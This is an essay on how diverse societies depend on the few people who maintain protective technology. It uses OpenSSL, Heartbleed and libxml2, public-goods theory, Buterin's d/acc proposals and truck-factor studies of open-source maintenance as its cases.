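# Who guards the guardians? How diverse societies depend on the few who maintain their protective technology

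## The problem and the argument behind it

"Who guards the guardians?" is the question of how people can keep control over those who protect them. For most of its history it concerned soldiers, police and rulers. It now applies to technology too, because people's safety depends partly on systems that only a few specialists know how to maintain, such as encryption software, vaccines and networks that monitor for new diseases. These specialists may not share the outlook of the people they protect, who in a diverse society also differ from each other in outlook.

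One of these systems is a software library called cryptography, a collection of ready-made code that other programs call on. Programs written in Python, a very widely used programming language, use it to encrypt data, sign documents and issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Trail of Bits, in *Shipping post-quantum cryptography to Python* (2026), reported 1.2 billion downloads in a single month and wrote that almost every Python program that uses cryptography does so through this library. Its two principal maintainers, Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that they do the work in their spare time. A bank, hospital or church that runs Python software, or pays a company that does, very likely relies on these two people without having heard of them.

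In January 2026 Kehrer and Gaynor announced that their library might eventually stop supporting OpenSSL, the older and larger cryptographic library that supplies its core ciphers. *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (Kehrer and Gaynor, 2026) draws on their 12 years of maintaining the library to argue that OpenSSL's 2021 redesign left it slower, harder to use and still poorly tested. They said they would begin adding some functions that work only with OpenSSL's forks, which are independent copies of the project continued by other maintainers. They granted that such changes have "substantial impact on our users" and said they would not hurry. They may well be right about OpenSSL, but their users had no vote on the decision and were advised to help improve OpenSSL.

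More people maintain OpenSSL itself, though not many more. OpenSSL Corporation (2026), which employs the team, reports around twenty people, including support and legal staff, and claims well over half a billion daily users, with uses including payment networks and medical devices. Both numbers come from an advertisement for its conference, and the number of users can only be a rough estimate.

In April 2014 many of those users learned what they had been relying on, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let outsiders steal passwords and other private data from a server. Half a million websites used the software. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) traced the mistake to an update written by a German graduate student, an unpaid volunteer, and approved by a British consultant. In a bulletin for a Texas medical centre, Shaffer urged readers to change their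 passwords on any site that had been vulnerable and was now repaired. The Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth, in *Heartbleed Bug*, told its parishes that Google supplied its email and other companies its web hosting and mailing lists. It had updated its own website, but said it had neither the capability nor the desire to become a tech-support provider. It could not say whether anyone had taken a reader's data: "There is no way to know. You should assume that it has."

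### Maintainers and the protected

A protective technology is a system whose main purpose is to prevent, detect or limit serious harm to the people it covers. The words "main purpose" exclude software that could cause serious harm if it failed but exists for another reason. For example, thousands of other software packages depend on libxml2, a library that reads files in a common data format called XML, and a flaw in it could do a great deal of damage. Few people maintain it, as with the cryptographic libraries, but it falls outside the definition because its main purpose is to read files.

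Maintainers are the people who can repair, change or switch off a protective technology, whether or not they own it or hold any office. After the Heartbleed bug was found in OpenSSL, the press gave much attention to Steve Henson and Steve Marquess. BGR's *Meet The Two Men Responsible For Protecting The Internet* credited Henson with roughly 60 per cent of OpenSSL's code, which makes him a maintainer under this definition. Marquess ran the foundation that raised the money, and wrote in an essay preserved by Zeus News that he was not qualified to carry Henson's keyboard when it came to coding, so he was not a maintainer.

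The protected are everyone whose safety depends on a protective technology they do not maintain. This can include experts such as Kehrer and Gaynor, who maintain one library but are among the protected when it comes to OpenSSL, whose source code they now describe as miserable to read.

A pluralist society is one whose members have lasting and reasonable disagreements about how to live. Because the disagreements are reasonable, they can't be treated as ignorance that better schooling would cure. OpenSSL's *Our Mission and Values* commits the project to serving such a public by stating that everyone should have security and privacy tools "whatever their personal beliefs are". But one set of technical choices may not suit everyone.

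### Why upkeep matters more than invention

Anyone can copy an invention once its design is public, but a protective technology needs upkeep each time the threat changes. Without it, the technology grows weaker even though its code stays the same. In 1977 a writer introducing a new cipher from MIT explained that it relied on the practical impossibility, "in any foreseeable future", of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. *Communities Manager at the OpenSSL Foundation* (jlericson, 2024) recounts that volunteers with 1,600 computers solved the published test message 17 years later, after eight months of work, and that one man did it in four hours in 2015. The cipher survives because people kept switching to larger numbers.

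In the next round, already under way, US federal policy gives the government's most important systems until the end of 2030 to switch to key exchange methods that should withstand quantum computers, and until the end of 2031 to do the same for digital signatures. Trail of Bits points out that policy alone cannot bring this about. Programs get their cryptography from libraries and cannot switch until those libraries offer the new methods. Meeting the deadlines therefore depends on maintainers like Kehrer and Gaynor, who said in January that they expected to offer the new algorithms with OpenSSL's forks but not with OpenSSL itself.

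Maintainers also face a threat from the volume of security reports they receive. By April 2026, according to OpenSSL Corporation, security reports to open-source cryptographic projects had risen by 1,500 per cent in about two months. The rise came from the spread of tools that write such reports, not from an increase in bugs. Most of the reports were noise, but somebody had to read them to find the few that were important.

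The access that lets maintainers repair a system also lets them damage it, usually by accident. The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL in an update. Kehrer and Gaynor describe a later release that contained a critical memory error. The project's automatic tests had caught the error on some machines, but the developers apparently blamed the failures on unreliable tests. So users' safety depends a good deal on whoever can currently change the code, and may depend very little on who invented the cipher thirty years earlier.

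### Juvenal's line and Plato's guardians

The Latin tag *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* comes from the sixth *Satire* of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the late first and early second centuries. In the poem, friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and set guards on her. The reply is that the guards will need guarding too, since a wife who plans ahead will begin with them. Modern editors tend to think that someone else added the lines. In a longer version, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep quiet about the woman's affairs in return for sexual favours. The line was later applied to politics. John Stuart Mill quoted it in his 1861 book on representative government, and people now often wrongly credit it to Plato.

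Plato did face the problem, though. His *Republic* describes an ideal city under a class of guardians whose task is close to the one at issue here. In the passage that Rashmee quotes in *Why are we comparing the virtues of democracy Vs epistocracy?*, they drop all other business and make "the maintenance of freedom in the State" their craft. Their upbringing and way of life are supposed to keep them honest. They hear only morally improving stories as children, own almost nothing as adults, and believe a "noble lie" that the god who made them mixed gold into their souls. Nearly all of these measures rely on the guardian's own character. Nobody outside the class checks on it, and when the discussion turns to drunkenness, Glaucon, one of the speakers, remarks that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Plato had separate reasons for thinking that the competent should rule, but his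 safeguard depends on trusting that the guardians' education worked.

### The argument

For a pluralist society and its protective technology, the old worry becomes an argument with five premises.

1. A diverse society needs some shared protection against catastrophe, that is, protection that covers many communities at once under one set of choices.
2. Only a few people can maintain it.
3. The others cannot judge how well they do so.
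4. The few have priorities that differ from those of the people they protect.
5. The others can neither leave nor replace them.

Therefore the others' freedom rests on the good will of the few.

If communities did not have to share any protection, each could run its own, and their disagreements would cause no trouble over protection. A common need becomes dependence because there are few maintainers, and OpenSSL's records support this for at least one project. OpenSSL (2023) found that the 20 people with permission to alter the official code had written 80 per cent of its non-trivial changes over the period it examined. In early 2026, the project's own staff did 78 per cent of the code reviews (OpenSSL, 2026). Funding has increased the number of maintainers slowly. OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014. OpenSSL (2023) reported that the project could pay eight full-time consultants,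 including some managers and administrators, and the team grew to around twenty after that. In 2014 the project also lacked available people, as Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts but nobody qualified who was free to do the work.

The premises about judgement and priorities depend on each other. If the protected could see how well the work was going, they could object in time, even to maintainers with odd priorities. Their inability to judge would matter only for honest mistakes if the maintainers wanted exactly what they want. Kehrer told Open Source Security that broken encryption looks the same to a developer as working encryption, as long as it still scrambles a message and restores it. A churchgoer is even less likely to notice the difference.

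Maintainers can have different priorities from users without meaning any harm. The cryptography library supports, roughly, the types of processor that one set of compiler tools can serve. That is a sensible limit for two volunteers to set, though it can exclude people with unusual machines. A more awkward case arose when OpenSSL's management committee voted to remove the promise "You can not pay us to get security patches in advance" from its security policy. The committee noted that it had no such service, but a handful of people had still reopened, on behalf of everyone, the question of whether early protection could be for sale.

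Whether the protected can leave depends on who they are. After Heartbleed, Google made its own fork of OpenSSL and, according to Communications of the ACM, had moved its entire codebase to it by October 2015, whereas the diocese changed its passwords. The fifth premise is therefore false for some of the protected and true, or nearly true, for others, and the conclusion follows only for the second group.

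That conclusion does not imply that anyone behaved badly. Marquess described a colleague who could have earned far more from contract work by neglecting OpenSSL, but consistently refused to do so. Good will was plentiful, but the people who depended on it had little other protection. The argument still has a gap, because its premises are about safety, skill and power, while its conclusion is about freedom. It needs a further claim about what freedom is. Someone who thinks people are free as long as nobody obstructs them will see no loss of freedom where the maintainers behave well, while someone who thinks uncontrolled power is itself a loss of freedom will see one already.

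### Plumbers, soldiers and hired agents

Everyone depends on other people's skills, and this usually does not threaten their freedom. A householder who cannot mend a pipe can still see whether it leaks and call another plumber. A surgeon's work is harder to judge, but a patient can often go to a different surgeon. The problem the argument describes arises only when people can neither judge the work nor go elsewhere. Scale makes it worse, because a plumber's mistake affects one house, while a fault in a shared software library reaches everyone who uses it, including those who chose carefully.

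An army can likewise protect people who can neither assess it nor find another, and Plato's guardians included the city's soldiers. But an army can compel civilians with its weapons, while maintainers can only alter the system or stop work. If they stop, the harm comes from repairs that nobody makes. For a time in 2025 libxml2 had no maintainer, and Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* quoted the project's notice to users that it was "foolish to use this software to process untrusted data". Two volunteers took the library over that December. The usual remedies against generals do not help much here, because a government can replace a commander the same day but cannot order somebody to understand hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

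Economists' standard model for reliance on a better-informed helper is the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who has their own interests and whose work the principal can only partly see. The remedy is some monitoring and a contract that rewards the agent for serving the principal's ends. The model is relevant here because hidden quality and diverging aims both appear in the five premises, but there may be no contract. In *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, Momjian shared with fellow database developers the security notice that libxml2 adopted in December 2025. The notice warns that the volunteers will work on the issues they find interesting, when they want to, and it offers the software "as is", without warranty, so a user with a complaint has nothing to enforce.

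There may also be no single principal. To write a contract together, the protected would first have to agree on what the maintainers should aim at, and in a pluralist society they may disagree about exactly that. In practice only some of the protected become principals. By 2023 OpenSSL drew its main income from just over 70 support contracts with companies that wanted, for instance, help with outdated versions or a government security certificate under their own brand. Marquess had said nine years earlier that, with very few exceptions, paying customers bought specific deliverables, and that their contracts did not fund the basic upkeep everyone else relied on.

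## Which protections have to be shared

The first premise is that local protection is not enough against some catastrophes. Local protection, such as a lock on a front door, is anything a person or community can run and adjust without others' consent. Shared protection is like a town's sea wall, which has one height even if residents disagree about the flood risk or the loss of the view. Most protective technologies mix the two, and how much of a technology has to be shared depends largely on how separate efforts combine.

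### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, such as safety from floods, is the sum of what people contribute to it. Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the weakest-link rule, the amount everyone gets equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Suppose three communities put in efforts of 9, 4 and 1. Each community gets protection of 14 if the efforts add up, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

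When protection depends on the sum of the communities' efforts, each has a reason to free ride. Suppose a unit of protection takes effort that a community values at 10, and benefits each of the three communities by 6. A community that adds a unit gives up 10 and gets back 6, so it won't add one, even though the three together would get 18 in benefits. Each can also hope to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

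Under the minimum rule there is much less to gain from that. The community contributing 9 is wasting eight units, and only the third community can raise protection by contributing more. If all three start by contributing the same amount, each must add one unit to raise protection by one. When the extra protection is worth 12 to each community and the contribution costs each 10, all three gain by contributing as long as the others do too. Hirshleifer concluded that this rule considerably reduces the usual shortage of public goods. He thought it explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

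But the three communities in that example all want the protection. If the third thinks it is worth very little, or objects to it on grounds of conscience, its low effort sets the level of protection for everybody. Hirshleifer described each contributor as having a veto. In a pluralist society, whoever disagrees most is the one who uses it, so the others have a strong motive to persuade, pay or force them. Payment may work on a community that is indifferent, but probably not on one that believes the measure is wrong.

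The maximum rule makes communities depend on the one that contributes most. Once the first community supplies 9, the other two add nothing by contributing, so they have every reason to stop. Stopping leaves them just as safe until the first community fails or changes its mind. Protection would then fall to 4 if the second community had kept up its work, and to zero if both had stopped. Hirshleifer found that this rule makes the shortage of public goods worse.

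Laboratory evidence supports his ranking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum, and reported that their experiments strongly confirmed the theory. Such games can test whether people will pay for something they all value, but they are weaker evidence about a community that doesn't want the thing at all.

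### Sorting real protections

Real protections seldom follow one rule exactly. The table gives the closest match for five of them, with software patches split into two steps.

| Protection | Closest rule | Whose failure matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor air filtering | Local for people in the room, sum for the wider epidemic | The building's owner |
| Vaccination | Local for the person vaccinated, sum with a threshold for others | People who decline, if there are enough of them |
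| Screening of DNA orders | Minimum | The least careful supplier |
| Vaccine design | Maximum | The best laboratory |
| Writing a software patch | Maximum | The program's maintainers |
| Installing a software patch | Local for an isolated machine, minimum for a connected network | The slowest operator |

DNA screening is the clearest case for a common rule. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Vitalik Buterin, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), noted that a customer can submit a genetic design and receive the DNA within five days. If nine suppliers refuse a dangerous order, the customer can still get it from a tenth that doesn't screen, so one supplier's decision not to screen weakens the protection for everyone.

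Vaccination can stop an outbreak even if some people decline it, and local protection can let more people decline. R0 is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case leads on average to R0 × (1 − v) new ones, so the outbreak shrinks once the share without immunity is below 1/R0. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain and has funded work on airborne disease, imagined a plague with an R0 of 18 on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He suggested that air filtering everywhere might cut it to 9. On those figures, filters would double the share who could go without a vaccine from about 6 per cent to 11 per cent.

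That calculation assumes that people mix evenly and that the vaccine blocks transmission completely. Buterin's halving is also a guess. He said in the same interview that the first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms but did not really prevent transmission. To the extent that a vaccine doesn't prevent transmission, it protects mainly the people who take it, which weakens the case for pressing others to take it.

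People who rely on software patches depend on both the maintainers who write them and the operators who install them. One correct repair to OpenSSL can serve every website that uses it, but each operator has to install it separately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where known flaws can remain unpatched for years or decades. Faster work by OpenSSL's maintainers would not make the users of these systems safer, because some systems cannot stop running long enough to be updated and others need software whose developer has gone out of business.

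So the first premise is true, but for two different reasons. The threat itself requires communities to share DNA screening, since one lax supplier exposes everybody. It doesn't require them to share a vaccine design or a patch, but they do because few people can produce a good one, which is the argument's second premise. If more people had that skill, communities would share fewer of these designs and patches.

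A protection can also start out local and end up run by a few organizations. Anyone may run an email server and filter their own spam, but Buterin wrote that the need to fight spam has left email with a few large providers and made it very hard to run an independent service. The Fort Worth diocese that got its email from Google could in principle have run its own server, but a diocese would be unlikely to want to.

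### The case for d/acc

Buterin's programme, d/acc, is the most developed proposal for reducing what has to be shared. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", as he explains in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025). "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up. He would favour those that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack, provided they don't also give power to a central authority.

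He joins the two aims because he thinks each supports the other. When attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody strong enough offers to protect them, and that protector may then stay in power for good. A small community can survive without a protector if defence is easy, and it doesn't have to depend on its neighbours' approval or on good people being in charge. If technology can make defence easier, it can reduce the need for guardians, which neither Plato's schooling nor any system of oversight would do.

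Defence also leaves a society with fewer things to decide together. Buterin argued that the faster people can make vaccines, the less they have to go after those who spread a disease, and that better tools for blocking and detecting scams would reduce fights over censorship. He believes groups are bad at deciding whom to punish. His evidence came from Gitcoin, a platform where many small donations determine how a larger pot of money is divided among public projects. He had proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's share, and many of them hated the idea. One dispute among cryptocurrency donors can't prove much about human nature, but the same worry arises in any society that tries to agree on what counts as an offence.

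Buterin distinguished two kinds of digital defence by how hard it is to agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees when a password is stolen, but people often disagree about misinformation, so any common defence against it has to take a side or find a way round the dispute. Buterin's favourite attempt is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on Twitter that displays notes approved by users from across the political spectrum. It is still a shared protection, with one algorithm for everyone, but its designers assumed that users would disagree.

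Shared choices are also risky, because one mistake affects everybody. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He contrasts his approach with schemes for universal surveillance, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear. In nine polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a single group, and a majority chose delay every time. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), was sympathetic but pointed out that Buterin's followers already tend to want alternatives to central control.

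### Switzerland and Zomia

Buterin's historical evidence for d/acc comes from places protected by their terrain. Switzerland devolves much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival to its mountains as well as skilful politics. He draws the same lesson from Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia. According to the political scientist James C. Scott, the peoples there long kept out of reach of the states in the valleys. By contrast, people on the open Eurasian steppe had to conquer others to avoid being conquered.

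Swiss history fits this only in part. French troops occupied the country in 1798 and replaced the old confederation with a centralised republic. Most of the population lives on the lower land north of the Alps. Historians still argue over how much the terrain, the army and Switzerland's economic usefulness to Germany each helped keep it out of the Second World War. Safety from invaders also did not determine how the Swiss treated each other. Swiss men gave women the vote in federal elections only in 1971.

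Scott argued that many hill peoples had moved uphill, and arranged their farming and social life, to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. Other scholars of the region doubt that flight explains as much as he claimed. Some hill groups also raided their neighbours for slaves, so living on ground that was easy to defend did not make everyone free. Scott wrote that his account makes little sense for the period after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and modern communications let states into the hills and the terrain no longer protected people as it had.

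Buterin also told 80,000 Hours that island powers tend to value freedom and trade, and gave the British Empire as an example, though it ruled many millions of people who had no say in its government. With so few cases, it is easy to find counterexamples such as mountainous, authoritarian North Korea and flat, liberal Denmark. History reasonably supports the modest claim that a small society is more likely to survive when it is hard to conquer, but it does not show that being easy to defend makes a society liberal.

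The comparison has another weakness that matters more here. The Alps needed no maintenance, so the Swiss did not rely on a few specialists to preserve them. A technology that serves the same purpose usually needs people to look after it, and those people may be able to shut it down or decide to support a different one.

### Who writes the updates in 2042

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin describes a successful response to a new virus that appears in 2042. Scientists identify its genetic sequence, and by the next day people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Open-source instructions, which anyone may read, copy and change, should follow within weeks for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility. Most people take no special steps, because buildings already filter their air. Roughly 60 per cent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if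 they test positive. The disease is gone in two months.

Much of this protection is local. Nobody has to order a lockdown, and a village that distrusts foreign factories could make its own vaccine. But other people wrote the overnight update and designed the vaccine, and the owners of the testers could hardly have done either themselves. They would notice a mistake only if the testers gave false alarms or stayed silent as people fell ill.

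The filters remove even a virus that nobody has named, and they would keep doing so for a while if every programmer in the story resigned. The tester is useless against the new disease without its update. Two devices can therefore look equally local on the day a household buys them, yet leave it dependent on others to very different degrees. In this respect, ventilation resembles the Alps more than the pocket tester does, although someone must still change the filters.

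Nielsen doubts that open source solves the problem. His browser is open source, so he can rewrite it in principle, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given". Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to change such software, and fewer still have the time. He expects technology to concentrate control among toolmakers, even benevolent ones. He thought that using a very capable AI to rewrite their own tools would give people back some of that control, but not much, because saying exactly what you want is itself a difficult skill. Still, open source lets a second expert check or continue the first one's work, which matters a good deal to the people being protected, even those who will never read the code.

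The essays leave open the harder question of who pays. Vaccine designs and patches follow the maximum rule, under which Hirshleifer expected the worst shortages, and Nielsen observed that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In *The political economy of d/acc*, Dourado (2024) answered this sort of worry by arguing that private parties have provided many public goods throughout economic history. Even if he is right, private provision still leaves everyone else dependent on the provider.

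Buterin's latest answer in 2025 was a method called deep funding. Earlier schemes had rewarded visible projects, and little money went to the obscure components they depended on. Under deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third. Anyone can submit an AI model to fill in the remaining comparisons, and the final weights favour the models that best match the jurors' judgments. This might get money to volunteers like those who maintain libxml2, but it would not train their replacements, at least not quickly.

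Even supporters have not settled what the money should fund. Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, described two questions as open: which technologies count as defensive, and how to measure the harm they prevent. Buterin also worries that people will relabel existing work. He told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something, people in the Ethereum world change perhaps 10 per cent of what they do and say the other 90 per cent served his vision all along.

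### Whether defence can keep up

Nielsen found the line between defence and attack surprisingly hard to draw. He noted that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine from them, though the vaccine is obviously not a weapon. So a purely defensive technology can give its owners power over the people who need it. A tool may also help attackers as readily as defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, and says that how to tip the balance towards safety remains an open question.

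*Superintelligence Strategy* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI often favours the attacker because an engineered disease spreads much faster than a cure can be developed and delivered, and because old infrastructure stays exposed while it waits for patches. The first point is strong against vaccines but weaker against filters, which work without a cure or any knowledge of the pathogen. The second is harder for d/acc to answer, since an open-source patch doesn't protect a power station that cannot shut down to install it.

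*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects more broadly that defensive acceleration would have to work well enough in every domain from which a catastrophe could come, and argues that it is unlikely to. This is Hirshleifer's minimum rule applied to threats, since excellent protection against plague does not help a society that falls to a cyberattack. The paper accepts that the approach could avoid some of the risks. That would be worth having, but a society would still need other safeguards. Nielsen considers an even worse case, in which there are "recipes for ruin", catastrophic technologies that almost anyone could make once they knew how. He thinks the only sensible policy may then be never to learn them, which would require someone to keep that knowledge from everybody else.

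Time is the other difficulty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them, while institutions keep responding at their old pace. Buterin had already heard a version of this argument from the AI safety community and called it the most compelling one against his first essay. His critics said people could build all the protective technologies he wanted if powerful AI were half a century away. But artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, looked likely to be three years away, and superintelligence another three. They argued that speeding up protective technologies would then not be enough, and that governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones.

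In the 2024 interview he said that his expectations ranged from five years to 500, so it made sense to work on defences across that whole range. He added that even in the five-year case, the long-term work helps people see what the extra time they are trying to gain is for. In the 2025 essay he went further and considered which regulation he would support if the time were short.

His first choice was to make users of AI legally liable for the harm they cause with it, and perhaps also the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He also suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while doing catastrophic damage, which would push them to improve their security. This targets the least secure equipment without telling anyone how to live. But liability might be a heavy burden for an organisation like the Fort Worth diocese, whose obvious response would be to buy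 protection from one of the few companies able to supply it.

### Three signatures a week

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that keeps it running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all such machines or for none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. The scheme would not cover phones and laptops.

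This emergency power is narrow. The signatories could not read anyone's data or choose whose machines to stop, and the scheme would place little burden on developers until a signatory refused to sign. But the signatories would still be new guardians. The machines run only if all three bodies sign, so each body has a veto over the world's industrial AI. If one signature were enough, a single careless or captured body could keep all the machines running. Choosing the number of signatures means deciding which failure is worse, and communities may reasonably disagree about that. Because the switch makes no exceptions, a refusal would also shut down any defensive AI running on the same hardware.

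Buterin calls both liability and the hardware switch stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The signatories would then have to extend their control to laptops, which the scheme was meant to avoid, or let it lapse and rely on whatever defences people had built by then.

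## How much a society depends on a few maintainers

The argument's second premise is that only a few people can maintain the protection a society shares. Testing it means finding out both how few maintainers there are and how much their users would lose without them, because two people can maintain a program that nobody depends on.

### What dependence is

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. A has power over B because B wants something that A can provide or withhold. His central equation makes A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

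P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence rises with how much B cares about the thing and falls as the thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. Emerson left open how these two factors combine because he thought only evidence from particular cases could settle that. The equation therefore helps compare relationships but doesn't give a unit for measuring them.

On this account, OpenSSL's maintainers have much more power over the Fort Worth diocese than over Google. Both need secure web traffic, but Google has its own fork and the staff to run it. The maintainers have this power even if they never use it, since Emerson defined power as the resistance one party could overcome in another.

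A society also depends more on its maintainers when switching to an alternative is difficult. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential service may have to do to leave a cloud provider, including rewriting its applications, moving large amounts of data and retraining its staff. A government can be legally free to leave but have no practical way to do so without interrupting the service. An alternative that takes two years to adopt is also of little help when a flaw must be fixed within days.

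### Counting who knows the code

One alternative to a maintainer is another person who knows the same system. Programmers have long worried about projects that lack such a person. In 1994 someone on the Python programming language's mailing list imagined the sudden death of its creator, Guido van Rossum. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

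The truck factor puts a number on this worry. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, found a way to estimate it from a project's record of changes. Their program starts by scoring each developer's knowledge of each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × (1 if they created the file, otherwise 0) + 0.164 × (number of changes they made) − 0.321 × ln(1 + number of changes others made)

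A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file. Suppose one person creates a file and later changes it five times, a second changes it ten times and a third changes it once. Their scores are about 4.4, 4.3 and 2.6, so only the first two count as authors. The weights used in the score come from earlier experiments on other software.

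The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Suppose a project has ten files, and A is the author of six, B of three and C of one. Removing A leaves only four files with an author, so the truck factor is 1. If B also became an author of four of A's files, the program would remove B first, but seven files would still have A or C as an author. The program would then have to remove A too, so the truck factor would be 2.

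Avelino and colleagues ran the program in 2015 on 133 popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The truck factor was 1 for 34 per cent of them and 2 for another 31 per cent. Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had the highest truck factor, 57.

These numbers depend heavily on which files the researchers count. The truck factor of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers left out a folder of thousands of short installation recipes. The method also treats all files as equally important and ignores how long ago anyone changed them.

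The researchers then asked the developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the program had picked out. Developers on 57 projects gave a clear answer; on 30 they agreed at least in part, and on 27 they disagreed. Most of those who disagreed and explained why said that others could take over. Two projects had already lost their one main author and carried on. Another, an app that GitHub had made and then dropped, was almost inactive.

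A truck factor measures how many people know a system now, but the premise is about how many could maintain it. Newcomers can learn, and the developers most often named documentation as what would help them. The difference matters less in an emergency, when nobody has time to learn. When a maintainer leaves, undocumented knowledge can also be lost. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an engineer recalled a tool for labelling AI training data whose developer graduated and stopped maintaining it. Later, the tool could be installed only because the engineer's own computer had a saved list of its components.

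Studies of larger samples have found both heavy dependence on a few developers and some ability to replace them. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 sample in which 57 per cent of projects had a truck factor of 1 and 25 per cent a truck factor of 2. According to *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of 1,932 popular projects found that developers abandoned many of them within a few years, though a fair number continued under new core developers.

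### Recent counts

Newer studies cover far more software. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) examined 189.9 million projects and counted how many developers it took to account for half of each project's commits, or recorded changes to the code. When each username was counted as a separate person, a single developer appeared to have made at least half the commits in 90 per cent of projects. The figure rose to 96 per cent once usernames belonging to the same person were combined.

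A collection this large probably includes many projects with hardly any users, so the 96 per cent figure may not hold for important software. In a 2025 post for Open Source Security, Josh Bressers found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code, had one maintainer. The share fell only at a billion downloads a month, where one package had a single maintainer and nine had more.

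Downloads still don't show how much other software would suffer if a package were not maintained. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) tried to estimate this for 718,750 Python packages in February 2026, in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its activity in the previous 90 days. A package's impact was the change in its score multiplied by the number of packages affected, which included the package itself and all those that relied on it directly or indirectly. For example, raising a package's score from 4 to 10 would have an impact of 6,000 if 1,000 packages were affected.

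730 packages, or 0.1 per cent, accounted for about 80 per cent of the total impact. Of these, 311 had a single maintainer. The calculation treats recent activity as a sign of good upkeep, so it may underrate a finished library that needs few changes. It also counts every member of an organisation that owns a package as a maintainer, even those who have never worked on the code, so the number of packages that depend on one person could be higher than 311.

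There are also important projects with many contributors. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) found that the 212 most active contributors to gdk-pixbuf, a library that loads images, made 80 per cent of its commits. The contrast with other studies comes partly from the share of commits used as the threshold. If three people had made six, three and one of ten commits, one person would be enough to reach half, but it would take two to reach 80 per cent. Still, no threshold would give a count of 212 for a project with only one contributor.

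All these methods assume that people understand the code they have contributed. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that this assumption no longer holds, because a developer can now accept AI-written code without understanding any of it and still be recorded as an author. If he is right, a team could have a truck factor of five but nobody who can repair the system. He offers no new data, and his argument is weaker for older code that people wrote by hand. But he makes the testable prediction that teams with healthy truck factors and poor understanding of their code will struggle to fix failures.

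There is strong evidence that much widely used software has very few active maintainers. But these counts don't separate protective technologies from other software, or show that outsiders could never learn the work. The claim that only a few people can maintain a technology is therefore best read as applying to the next few days or weeks, and over several years it is often false.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

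Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows what can happen when a protective technology has too few maintainers. The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, states its length and asks for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so someone could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory.

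The flaw was in versions of OpenSSL released from March 2012 and became public in April 2014. During those two years anyone could have read the code, and many companies had good reason to, but each could hope that someone else was doing it. Hirshleifer expected this kind of free riding where one good effort serves everyone. Within weeks of the disclosure, about a dozen large technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. More maintainers might still have missed the bug, since a second person had approved the faulty update, but they would have had more time to look for it.

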